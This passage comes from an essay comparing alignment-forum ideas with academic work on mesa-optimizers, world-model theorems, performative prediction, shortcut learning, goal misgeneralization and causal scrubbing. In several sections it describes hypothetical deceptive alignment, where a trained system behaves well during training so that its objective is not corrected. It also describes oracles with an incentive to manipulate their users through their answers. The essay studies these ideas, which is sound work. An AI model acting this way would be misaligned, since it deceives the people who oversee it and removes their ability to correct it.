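Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through options, such as actions or plans, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", since the model is one level below the process that trained it.

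The definition depends on how a system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did. Most image classifiers are like the bottle cap, since training optimizes them but they don't optimize anything themselves.

Developers train a mesa-optimizer on a *base objective*, and the model's own search uses a *mesa-objective*, which nobody writes down. Training only favors models that behave well on the training data, so the model can end up with any mesa-objective that leads to good behavior on that data.

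Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system trained to reach the door in a maze, where every door in training is red, so the objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behavior. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, a system with the second objective would skillfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. The *inner alignment problem* is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. In the most extreme failure, a capable system with the wrong objective would behave well during training only to keep training from changing that objective.

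### When training should produce one

Hubinger and colleagues argued that varied tasks favor mesa-optimizers. They measured optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training supplies P bits in total and the model faces N kinds of situations, each of which needs a different response. Building a model that can do x bits of its own searching costs training f(x) bits. Training spreads the rest over all N situations, but the model can apply its own x bits to whichever situation it is in. The best x is therefore the one that maximizes

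(P − f(x))/N + x

As an invented example, suppose training can apply P = 10,000 bits of optimization in total, and getting the model to do x bits of its own searching in each situation uses f(x) = x² of them. For N situations, the best x is then N/2. With 10 situations, the model should do 5 bits of searching, which is 0.5 percent of the total optimization applied to each situation. With 100 situations, it should do 50 bits, or 40 percent. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it explains why a network might learn to search even if nobody wanted it to.

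In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, every sequence followed a new random rule. This is an extreme case of such variety, and the results match the 2019 argument well.

Hubinger and colleagues knew the 2016 papers by Wang and others and by Duan and others on networks that run their own learning procedures. They wrote that such research seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other existing work in machine learning. They were sometimes cautious, writing of what the earlier researchers "claim" to have produced, but in a footnote they cited Duan and others as having demonstrated that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. Hubinger and colleagues themselves contributed a general account of when learned optimizers might appear unintentionally, and a warning about the objectives of such optimizers.

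They also expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They thought researchers would probably need a purpose-built, artificial set-up to produce it sooner. Small transformers trained on regression problems fit that description fairly well.

### The case for calling it mesa-optimization

In-context gradient descent seems to have all the parts a mesa-optimizer requires. The options are the possible rules w, the objective is the squared error on the examples, and the network uses the rule it finds to answer the query. This inner objective differs from the base objective, which measures prediction error over the whole training set rather than on the examples in a single input.

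Forum readers noticed this soon after von Oswald and colleagues' first paper came out. The LessWrong post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* summarized the results, and the commenter davidad called them "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The poster thought Duan and others had already shown mesa-optimization, and was more interested in the evidence about how the network did it.

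Some readers objected that the network wasn't pursuing anything in the outside world. Another reader answered that the 2019 definition doesn't require this. If only a power-seeking system counted as an optimizer, ordinary gradient descent, which trains the networks, wouldn't be one either.

Later academic work uses "mesa-optimizer" in the same broad way. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, if the first item of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution, training a one-layer linear transformer to predict the next item teaches it to carry out one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. The paper calls the trained transformer a mesa-optimizer. It also shows that the transformer recovers the true distribution of the data only under a stronger condition, so a network can be a mesa-optimizer in this sense and still learn the wrong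 rule.

### Is the objective in the network?

The forum writer nostalgebraist objected to davidad's claim because the 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective, which nostalgebraist didn't think these transformers had. The transformers computed one fixed formula that happened to be the derivative of a loss. Nobody could make them use a different loss, as one could with a program that can take the derivative of any function.

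The two examples from the previous section, (1, 2) and (2, 4), show the difference. Starting from zero, a gradient step on the squared error multiplies each x by its y, and with η = 0.4 it predicts 6 for the query 3. A step on the absolute error would use only the sign of each y:

w = (η/N) Σ sign(yᵢ) xᵢ

The absolute-error step predicts 1.8 and would still predict 1.8 if the second example were (2, 400), but the attention layer's prediction would jump to about 481. The layer always multiplies by y, so it can't switch to minimizing absolute error, and it never computes an error score that could be replaced.

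Nostalgebraist considered the label meaningless without this ability to switch, because for any program one can define a function that is highest when the program does what it already does. Hubinger and colleagues had made the same point about bottle caps, which perfectly optimize the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. They required an explicit objective partly to exclude such cases.

But the requirement may be too strict. A short script that repeatedly subtracts η(wx − y)x from w doesn't evaluate the loss either, and using a different loss would mean rewriting it. Most programmers would still say it runs gradient descent. The post's author found it sensible to define an optimizer as a retargetable search process, but wasn't sure how to apply the definition. Would it be enough if a prompt could switch the network between three losses, or if changing one number inside the network could?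 How much of the circuit could change before it became a different circuit?

Von Oswald and colleagues' 2023 paper somewhat strengthens the case for an objective. The first layer of its networks builds pairs of neighboring items, which are in effect a small training set. The network therefore represents the data that define its objective, and these data change with every input. The squared-error form of the objective is still built into the arithmetic. Whether that counts as explicit representation depends partly on how the term is defined, though nostalgebraist was right that the network is much less flexible than a general optimizer.

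### Is there a search?

A single attention layer applies one formula without comparing candidate rules. The forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* points out that a linear attention layer is equivalent to one matrix multiplication. It would be odd to call every matrix multiplication a search, even if some give the same answer as a gradient step.

Deeper networks are better candidates for mesa-optimizers. If each layer improves on the previous layer's answer, the network moves through possible answers the way training moves through possible weights, which Hubinger and colleagues count as search. But a good final answer doesn't show that the layers worked this way. One forum commenter noted that Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformers could learn small two-layer networks from examples about as well as 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Twelve layers can't take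 5,000 steps one at a time, so these transformers must have used a shortcut.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, written in the winter 2022 cohort of a training program for alignment researchers, argues that the question is badly posed. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who doesn't have time to work through many lines of play and relies on habits formed over years of doing so. The authors expected networks to use a similar mixture of rules of thumb and fragments of search. On this view, models do a little more mesa-optimization with each generation, with no clear point at which it begins.

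They also noted that, read literally, the definition might count attention as search, because attention scans many inputs and gives some more weight than others. They found this reading unhelpful and cared instead about whether a model could make long-term plans that might cause serious harm. On their scale, a language model that reasons step by step was near the low end, one that also had a good memory was in the middle, and a system that could simulate large parts of the world and choose among the outcomes was at the top. A transformer that fits a straight line would rank close to zero.

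Von Oswald and colleagues also built a *mesa-layer*, a new kind of attention layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly. A network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer predicted better than any of their other models, including much deeper ones. The researchers wrote the layer's optimization procedure themselves, so despite its name, it doesn't produce a mesa-optimizer in the original sense. Hubinger and colleagues had proposed building optimization into a model to make mesa-optimizers less likely, since the model would then benefit less from learning its own optimizer.

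### Could the objective go wrong?

The two objectives can differ even in these toy networks. For example, the sequence-trained networks fitted false pairs in regression problems. Like the system that looked for red things, they had learned an objective that was right only during training.

The consequences are very different, however, because the networks only made worse predictions for a while. They couldn't act on the world and had nothing to gain by hiding the mistake. One forum reader gave the example of a model that searches for the x that minimizes (x² − 2)². This is optimization, but its result, the square root of 2 or its negative, is harmless. The reader argued that most objectives are safe to optimize, and that the worry applies to systems that judge their outputs by the effects those outputs would have on the world.

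Another commenter agreed that the transformers weren't doing this, but thought the result still mattered. Some people had doubted that training would ever favor an internal optimization algorithm, since it might be too complicated or inefficient. The experiments weaken that argument, but not the separate argument that training would favor optimizers that only try to predict well over optimizers with plans for the world.

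In-context gradient descent meets the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer on a generous reading, but it lacks the features that made Hubinger and colleagues worry. Deception, as they describe it, requires an objective that lasts through many rounds of training, so that the system has a reason to protect it. The regression objective in these experiments exists only while the network is reading one input. The academic finding shares a term and part of a mechanism with the forum warning, but even if the finding held for every language model, it would not show that the warning is correct.

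### How the word changed

The academic papers did not use the word consistently, even between versions of the same paper:

| Text | What the abstract says about trained transformers |
|---|---|
| First paper, as released in December 2022 | They "implement gradient descent in their forward pass" |
| First paper, later version | They "become mesa-optimizers" |
| Second paper, early version | They may have an "architectural bias towards mesa-optimization" |
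| Second paper, October 2024 version | Training gives rise to "a subsidiary learning algorithm" |

The first paper's abstract included the word only after the LessWrong discussion. In that discussion, Johannes von Oswald, the paper's first author, thanked the post's author for the summary and said he was working on a second version. The thread may have encouraged him and his colleagues to use the word more prominently, but they could have known the 2019 paper already.

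In the second paper, a 2024 workshop abstract, von Oswald and colleagues gave mesa-optimization their own definition, a learned two-step process in which the model constructs an internal learning objective and then finds a solution through optimization. This definition keeps the idea of an inner objective but doesn't mention that the objective might be the wrong one.

The October 2024 abstract replaced "mesa-optimization" with "subsidiary learning algorithm" and also changed the claim. The early version suggested that transformers perform so well because of a bias in their architecture. The later one instead credits training on next-token prediction, and reports what the researchers found in models trained on artificial sequences. They gave no reason for the new wording, but it is easier for most machine learning researchers to understand and avoids the dispute over what counts as an optimizer.

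The main text still uses "mesa-optimizer" throughout. The discussion credits Hubinger and colleagues and presents the results as a concrete toy model of mesa-optimization that complements their theoretical work. The rest of the discussion covers network design, fast weights and theories of the brain, but not inner alignment. The academics therefore borrowed the term openly and with proper credit, but used it for the mechanism and mostly did not address the safety problem.

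### Search in networks that play games

Games provide evidence closer to the original meaning of "mesa-optimizer", because a player must choose among actions with consequences. The best chess and Go programs of 2019 combined a network with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that an ordinary network that learned to play chess well without this help would plausibly have to learn something like tree search itself.

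*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, by contrast, predicted that networks that play chess or solve mazes would rely on rules of thumb, since a network with a fixed number of layers has little room to repeat the same procedure. But it allowed that such a network might do some search to a limited depth, and said that its arguments would need rethinking for recurrent networks, which can reuse the same layers many times.

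Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without its hand-written search. In difficult positions, the network's choice of move depended heavily on information it had stored about squares involved in later moves. A simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92 percent accuracy. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but not yet that it performs a full tree search, because it could be following one promising line without comparing it with others.

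The evidence from Sokoban is stronger. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. In January 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play it with no built-in planner. The network solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect if it were planning.

Bush and colleagues (2025) found plans inside a network of this design. They could read the moves and box pushes it planned from its activity, and watch the plan develop over successive rounds of computation. When they altered the plan, the network's behavior changed to match. The process resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced parts of the mechanism in another network of the same design and found activity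 that works somewhat like a score, because its strength helps determine which version of a plan the network keeps.

A network that develops several plans and keeps the best one is much closer to the 2019 definition than a network that fits a line. Since the Sokoban network is recurrent, it falls under the exception in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*. This result still doesn't confirm the warning, because a network can search well for exactly what its developers wanted.

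Guez and colleagues released their paper on the Sokoban network five months before Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", so the network was developed independently of the term. The later studies are less independent of the forums. Erik Jenner had co-written the 2023 forum critique of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, and several of the researchers who looked inside the Sokoban networks work on AI safety. Their results are useful tests of an idea already familiar in their community, but they aren't a separate discovery of it.

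## Less famous pairs, and cases where academics came first

People noticed the three famous pairs because their ideas match so well. Four less famous pairs show more fully how forum ideas relate to academic ones, and in one of them academics published the whole method first.

### Selection theorems and world models

Evolution selects organisms that reproduce, and gradient descent selects networks with low loss. In September 2021, Wentworth proposed a search for *Selection Theorems*, general results about the kinds of agent that such processes favor. One question is whether a successful agent needs a model of the world and, if so, what form the model takes. He expected that good enough answers to such questions would solve most of the hardest parts of alignment.

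This was a broad research program rather than a claim that could turn out to be false. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Linda Linsefors offered a paper she had co-written for the 2021 NeurIPS conference, and Wentworth agreed that it contained a selection theorem. The paper was about learning algorithms in situations where the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions affect the outcome. If that counts, many other proofs about what successful agents have in common would too, so later academic matches were likely.

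*Selection Theorems* also listed some existing examples, including the *good regulator theorem*, from a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby called "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat does with a room. According to the forum post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, but people disagree about whether it proves what its title states. Conant and Ashby did show that, under strong assumptions, an ideal regulator can respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. But a heater that never turns on meets this condition if staying off is always the best response, and few people would call it a model of the room.

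The mathematician John Baez criticized the paper on his blog in 2016. Wentworth also criticized it in February 2021 and offered a repaired version, the "gooder regulator" theorem, in which the regulator has to compress its observations into a summary before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that always allows the best response must contain the probabilities the regulator should assign to the system's possible states. The theorem is much more specific than the later call for selection theorems, and it contains an idea central to the academic proofs, that an agent facing a wide variety of tasks must have a model.

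Richens and Everitt, two researchers at Google DeepMind, published the first of those proofs in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They consider agents that have to cope with known changes to their environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so good decisions depend on knowing how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

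Suppose an agent makes the best possible decision after every such change. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of the kind they study, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causes of everything that matters to its goal. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, so it excludes most of robotics and reinforcement learning.

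### How to read a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules. It always knows the current state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here means a good estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state.

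The proof extracts P by giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 70 percent of the time. We tell it to push the door ten times and let it choose between two ways to succeed:

- the door opens at most r times, or
- the door opens more than r times.

The robot shows its choice by its first action. With r = 6, the first option succeeds 35 percent of the time, so a good robot takes the second. With r = 7, the first succeeds 62 percent of the time, so the robot switches to it. Anyone who sees an ideal robot switch at 7 can infer that the door opens between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 70, which narrows the range to between 69.4 and 70.4 percent. The robot's choices therefore contain an estimate of P, even if its designers never gave it a model of the door.

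Real agents make mistakes. Let n be the largest number of steps in the agent's goals, and suppose it achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could, this is 0.14 when n is 51 and 0.014 when n is 5,001. Even an unreliable agent must have accurate information about its environment if it can achieve long enough goals. Rare events are an exception, since the error can be large compared with a very small P.

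An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a world model. To open a door right now, a robot only has to know which kind of push works best, not how often it works. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover those probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As they increased the agent's training from 500 steps to 10,000, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 for goals of depth 50. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so it is more robust than the proof guarantees. But these agents had explicit world models, which the method had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the method works, but not that agents built without a world model acquire one.

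The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent uses its model to plan. The agent's policy, the rule that determines its actions, must contain the information, but possibly in a form the agent never consults.

### An academic answer to Wentworth's question

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, which real agents rarely can. Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) and Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) both extended it. Nayebi, at Carnegie Mellon University, calls his results selection theorems and cites Wentworth's post for the term. He assumes only that the agent does well on average over a family of prediction tasks, and allows its choices to involve randomness.

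One of Nayebi's theorems is about memory. Suppose a delivery robot reaches the same junction on two days and has to bet on whether the road ahead is open. On one day, it passed a flood warning earlier, and the road is open with a probability of 25 percent. On the other, there was no warning, and the probability is 75 percent. If the robot doesn't remember whether it saw a warning, it must bet the same way on both days, or randomize with the same odds. Its bets then succeed 50 percent of the time on average, compared with 75 percent if it remembers and bets accordingly. An agent that does better than 50 percent must have a memory that distinguishes the two situations.

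Another result is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis. If two agents do nearly perfectly on the same tasks and remember no more than the tasks require, each agent's memory determines the other's. Nayebi presents this as a possible explanation for the convergence that Huh and colleagues describe. But what the agents converge on depends on the tasks, so agents with different tasks could end up with different memories, like the players with different goals in the grid game.

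Wentworth was also interested in modularity, the tendency of evolved systems to have fairly separate parts. He told AXRP in 2022 that researchers didn't yet have the right language for it, and that he wanted a measure of how information flows between parts. Nayebi proves that if tasks come in separate blocks, a successful agent's memory must keep the distinctions that each block requires. He calls this informational modularity. A memory without separate parts could also keep these distinctions, so the result doesn't establish the kind of modularity that Wentworth wanted to explain.

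The two DeepMind papers cite Wentworth's post on the good regulator theorem, but only for his criticism of the original. They don't discuss his repaired version, which is more relevant to their results, or cite the call for selection theorems. Richens and Everitt present their theorem as a more precise, causal version of the 1970 one. They knew of Wentworth's post, so this isn't a parallel discovery. The similarity comes mainly from a shared starting point, since all of them were trying to prove the claim in Conant and Ashby's title.

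Wentworth also deserves some credit for foresight, since he argued in 2021 that varied tasks force an agent to have a model. But his theorem was about the smallest summary that allows perfect play, while Richens and colleagues can recover the real probabilities, within a bounded error, from an imperfect agent's choices. Nayebi acknowledges borrowing the term.

### Predictions that change the outcome

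Even an oracle, a system that only answers questions and so looks safer than an agent, can affect the world because people act on its answers. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke warned that most oracles would have a reason to manipulate their users through their answers. In 2019, Armstrong argued on LessWrong that self-confirming predictions, which are accurate only because people believe them, can be arbitrarily bad.

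One of Armstrong and O'Rorke's remedies was the *counterfactual oracle*. Occasionally, a random event hides the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle earns its reward only then. It therefore gains nothing by influencing readers and does best by answering as if nobody would see the answer.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied a similar problem in ordinary machine learning. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default, for example, charges those borrowers more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a data point z. A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

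θ_S = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S)

Retraining a stable model on the new data leaves it unchanged. A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss after we take its own influence into account:

θ_O = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The only difference is that in the second formula the data change along with the model. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster announces the probability p that a bank will fail. Frightened customers withdraw their money, so the true probability of failure becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives.

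| Announced probability | True probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the forecast of 50 percent is accurate, and it is also the stable one. A forecaster who starts at 90 percent and keeps updating to the observed failure rate announces 82 percent, then about 76, and gradually approaches 50. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if the data don't depend too strongly on the model.

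But the stable forecast also has the highest loss in the table. To minimize loss, a forecaster should announce 0 or 100 percent, because a confident forecast makes the outcome easier to predict. Both forecasts are false, and announcing 100 percent nearly ruins the bank. Armstrong worried about this kind of behavior, but Perdomo and colleagues, who treat low loss as the aim, call such solutions optimal. If the bank had a 20 percent chance of failing with no forecast, a counterfactual oracle would announce 20 percent. Readers' reactions would raise the true figure to 26 percent, so the forecast would be slightly wrong, but the oracle would have no incentive to push it further.

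Perdomo and colleagues describe the same feedback as Armstrong, but they ask when retraining settles down and how good the result is, while Armstrong asks what a capable predictor has an incentive to do. Perdomo and colleagues cite no forum writing, and their sources include sociological work on how economic theories change markets.

Both also had much older predecessors. Merton, mentioned earlier for his work on multiple discovery, introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using a run on a healthy bank as his main example. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can often be accurate even though people react to it, because there is some forecast that their reactions will confirm. This is the idea behind a stable prediction. The pair is a case of common inheritance, and each group then added something different.

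Later work joined the two lines. In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied scoring rules that normally reward honest forecasts, such as the squared loss above. They proved that when forecasts affect outcomes, the report with the best expected score generally isn't what the forecaster believes. A suitable rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honest if the forecaster's influence is limited and there are only two possible outcomes, but this is impossible with more than two. Three of the four authors had posted early results on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. Oesterheld was also one of Linsefors's co-authors on the paper that Wentworth accepted as a selection theorem.

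Rubi Hudson, another of the four, proposed a different solution in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). A decision-maker asks several predictors what would happen after each possible action and scores them against one another. Because one predictor's gain is another's loss, none benefits from steering the decision toward an action whose result is easy to predict.

### Shortcuts and wrong objectives

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the inner alignment problem with a system that might learn to look for red things instead of doors. A year later, two academic papers described similar failures in ordinary neural networks.

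In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more challenging conditions. A network that recognizes cows by the grass around them may miss a cow on a beach. In their toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons, but the two shapes always appeared in different parts of the training pictures. When the shapes moved, the network still classified them by position.

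D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described the problem more generally in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on normal photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted ones.

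They also used a simple model of an epidemic to show why more of the same data may not help. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Suppose one model has rates of 0.5 and 0.3 per day, and another has 0.3 and 0.1. Both predict early growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit data from the early weeks equally well. But the first predicts that about 68 percent of people will eventually catch the disease, and the second predicts 94 percent.

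All three groups agree that good performance in training does not show which rule a network has learned. Hubinger and colleagues add that the network may have its own objective, pursue it competently in new situations, and even hide it to avoid correction. A classifier that relies on grass may have no such objective. It gets worse at its task in new situations, but nobody would say it is trying to find grass. If shortcuts were widespread but no network had an objective, the academic claims would be true and the forum warning false.

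The resemblance is therefore close on the general problem but only loose on the specific danger. Neither academic paper cites Hubinger and colleagues, and neither needed to, because research on the general problem predates their work. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros published a well-known study of bias in image collections in 2011. In March 2019, three months before Hubinger and colleagues' paper, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that a classifier had recognized horses partly by a photographer's copyright tag.

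Later experiments tested a part of the forum claim that shortcut learning doesn't cover, which is that a system can keep its abilities but apply them to the wrong goal, much like the one in the maze with red doors. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a system on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the system still avoided obstacles and enemies skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end.

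This result counts in favor of Hubinger and colleagues, who had described this type of failure three years earlier. It isn't independent support, because the experimenters knew the earlier work and set out to produce the failure. It also doesn't show that the network searched for plans or represented an objective, and it gives no evidence of deception.

### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

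In the last pair, academics published first. Both sides wanted to test explanations of what happens inside a neural network. For example, if a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, a researcher might want to test the hypothesis that it first computes x + y at a certain location and then adds z.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used *interchange interventions* to test explanations of how a network works. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that the activity at one location represents the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records the activity at that location, which should represent 9. The researcher then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activity at that location with the recorded activity. If the explanation is right, the output should change from 6 to 12,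 since 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues applied this method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on the language model BERT matched parts of a logical procedure for the task, while a simpler network did not.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, posted its method, causal scrubbing, on the Alignment Forum in December 2022, about a year and a half later. Lawrence Chan, the first author of *Causal Scrubbing*, soon afterwards co-wrote the critique of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. To test an explanation of how a network works, the researcher replaces activity inside the network with activity from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right. If the network then performs much worse, the explanation has left something out.

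To scrub the network's calculation of 4 + 5 + 3, for example, the researcher can take the activity at the location from any input in which x + y is 9, such as 4, 5 and 6. Everything else can come from any input in which z is 3, such as 1, 2 and 3. The output should still be 12. The interchange intervention produces the same altered network and predicts the same answer, but Geiger and colleagues describe the test as checking whether the network responds to a change as the explanation predicts, while in causal scrubbing it is described as checking whether the network's performance survives a replacement that shouldn't matter.

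Redwood's version also had practical advantages. It replaces everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and summarizes the result as the share of the network's performance that remains. The team tried it on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance and on induction heads in a small language model. Some plausible explanations accounted for only part of the performance.

Six months later, Erik Jenner, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev compared the two methods and some related ones on the Alignment Forum. Garriga-Alonso had helped develop causal scrubbing. The three described the methods in a common mathematical framework and discussed cases where the same explanation passes under one method and fails under another. A later paper by Geiger and others includes causal scrubbing among the methods that the theory of causal abstraction covers.

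Academics clearly came first here. Geiger and colleagues built on earlier academic work on when one causal model is a simplified version of another, and they owed nothing to the forums. It is less clear how much Redwood's forum version owed to their work. The Geiger paper had appeared at a major conference a year earlier, so Redwood may have drawn on it, but researchers who replace parts of a network to see what changes could easily arrive at a similar test on their own.

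### Which way the ideas went

In every pair except the simulator account, academics had published the shared part of the idea, or much of it, before the forum version appeared. Researchers were discussing self-fulfilling forecasts in 1948, training networks to learn in 2001, and comparing networks' representations in 2015. If we compare only the best-known texts, the forums came first in six of the seven pairs. Forum writers usually added a claim about very capable systems, such as what an oracle would have an incentive to say or what goals a mesa-optimizer might have.

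Academics also openly adopted forum ideas or terms in three of the seven pairs: "simulator", "mesa-optimizer" and "selection theorem".

Three in seven isn't an estimate of how often this happens, because the pairs aren't a random sample. Each pair is here because somebody had already noticed a resemblance, so ideas without a counterpart are missing. Even with a random sample of seven, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 82 percent.

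A different choice of pairs could also change which side appears to have come first. Updateless decision theory, which forum writers developed from 2009, resembles what philosophers already called resolute choice, the policy of sticking to a plan that was best when you made it. A rule known on LessWrong as conservation of expected evidence follows directly from the law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability theory. With those two included, academics would have published the shared idea first in eight pairs out of nine, but that figure would depend just as much on who chose the examples.

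## How the two communities give credit

Machine learning conferences expect a paper to include a related work section, where authors describe earlier research and explain what they have added. Forum posts rarely have one. This difference probably explains some of the missing citations in the pairs above, although neither custom ensures that the right person gets credit.

### References and links

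Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, point out that a reference names the person who had an idea, places a claim among existing research, and lets readers check it. Authors who cite a famous article and overlook the original source credit the wrong person and show that they don't know the subject well. Many forum writers are amateurs by academic standards, and Radu and Rocher add that amateurs and beginners tend to produce more breakthroughs than established researchers but get fewer citations than the established researchers who follow up their work.

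Academics may overlook a blog post because it doesn't appear in the journals and proceedings they read, and because no referee has approved it. When one forum member showed some posts to people working in machine learning, some had never heard of the writers and assumed there was a reason for that. Others couldn't judge the posts because the arguments weren't tied closely enough to code and mathematics.

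Some forum members have tried to make posts easier to cite. In a discussion on *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform*, one commenter considered letting authors request a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals attach to papers. Another mentioned a blogging platform run by neuroscientists that already gave every post a DOI. Almost all of its posts came from the organizers and their close friends, so DOIs alone apparently don't attract a community.

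Forum writers use links instead of references. Links are quick to add and take the reader straight to the source, but they don't show how the new post differs from it. They also tend to lead to other posts, which the writer and readers already know.

There seem to be no published figures on how often machine learning papers cite the forums, or the reverse. A fair count would be difficult, partly because some forum texts also exist as papers. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, released one text in both forms, so a search for links to the forums would miss anyone who cites only the paper.

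### Chan's change of mind

Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the 2023 critique of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, spent much of 2022 urging forum writers to add related-work sections. Even good research posts lacked them, including Neel Nanda's account of how a small network does modular arithmetic.

Chan thought that many people on LessWrong were repeating academic work or would have benefited from knowing it, and that writing a related-work section would make them read that work. A draft from that year adds that posts without such a section are often unclear about which of their claims are new. Chan also wanted academics to engage with good research from outside universities, and expected them to find it easier to read in a familiar format.

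Some forum writers resisted including a related-work section because they felt it would force them to "share credit with academics". Others believed the academic literature contained nothing useful to them. Chan found both objections rather silly. A good related-work section often explains what is wrong with existing work, so it can strengthen an author's claim to have done something new. Chan agreed that academics rarely had the exact answer a forum writer needed, and that people who dismissed AI safety research as "already done in 1985" were generally wrong.

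By 2026 Chan expected much less from these sections. AI safety had become a more academic subject, so its researchers needed less encouragement to write for academics. While reviewing papers for machine learning conferences, Chan had also found that many authors misrepresented the work they cited or seemed to have read only the abstract. Having to write the section taught them some names but rarely led them to search systematically, and language models now let them write it with even less reading.

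Chan still thinks knowing the literature is valuable, but now thinks that junior researchers mostly lack the skills to read it, not the motivation. They may not know how to read a paper quickly or check that they have understood it. Chan therefore thinks that teaching those skills, or writing literature reviews for others to use, would help more than a rule about format.

This is only one researcher's experience, but it suggests that a reference list is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because an author may cite a paper without having learned anything from it.

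### The dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Forum writers sometimes discuss academic work at length and still leave its author feeling ignored. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI safety researcher at MIT, made this complaint in a five-day argument on Twitter with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. The argument probably took place in 2025, because one participant mentioned that roughly two years had passed since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

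The main example was *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others introduced in 2016. In CIRL, a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The robot has to infer them from the person's behavior, so while it is uncertain, it may have a reason to accept correction.

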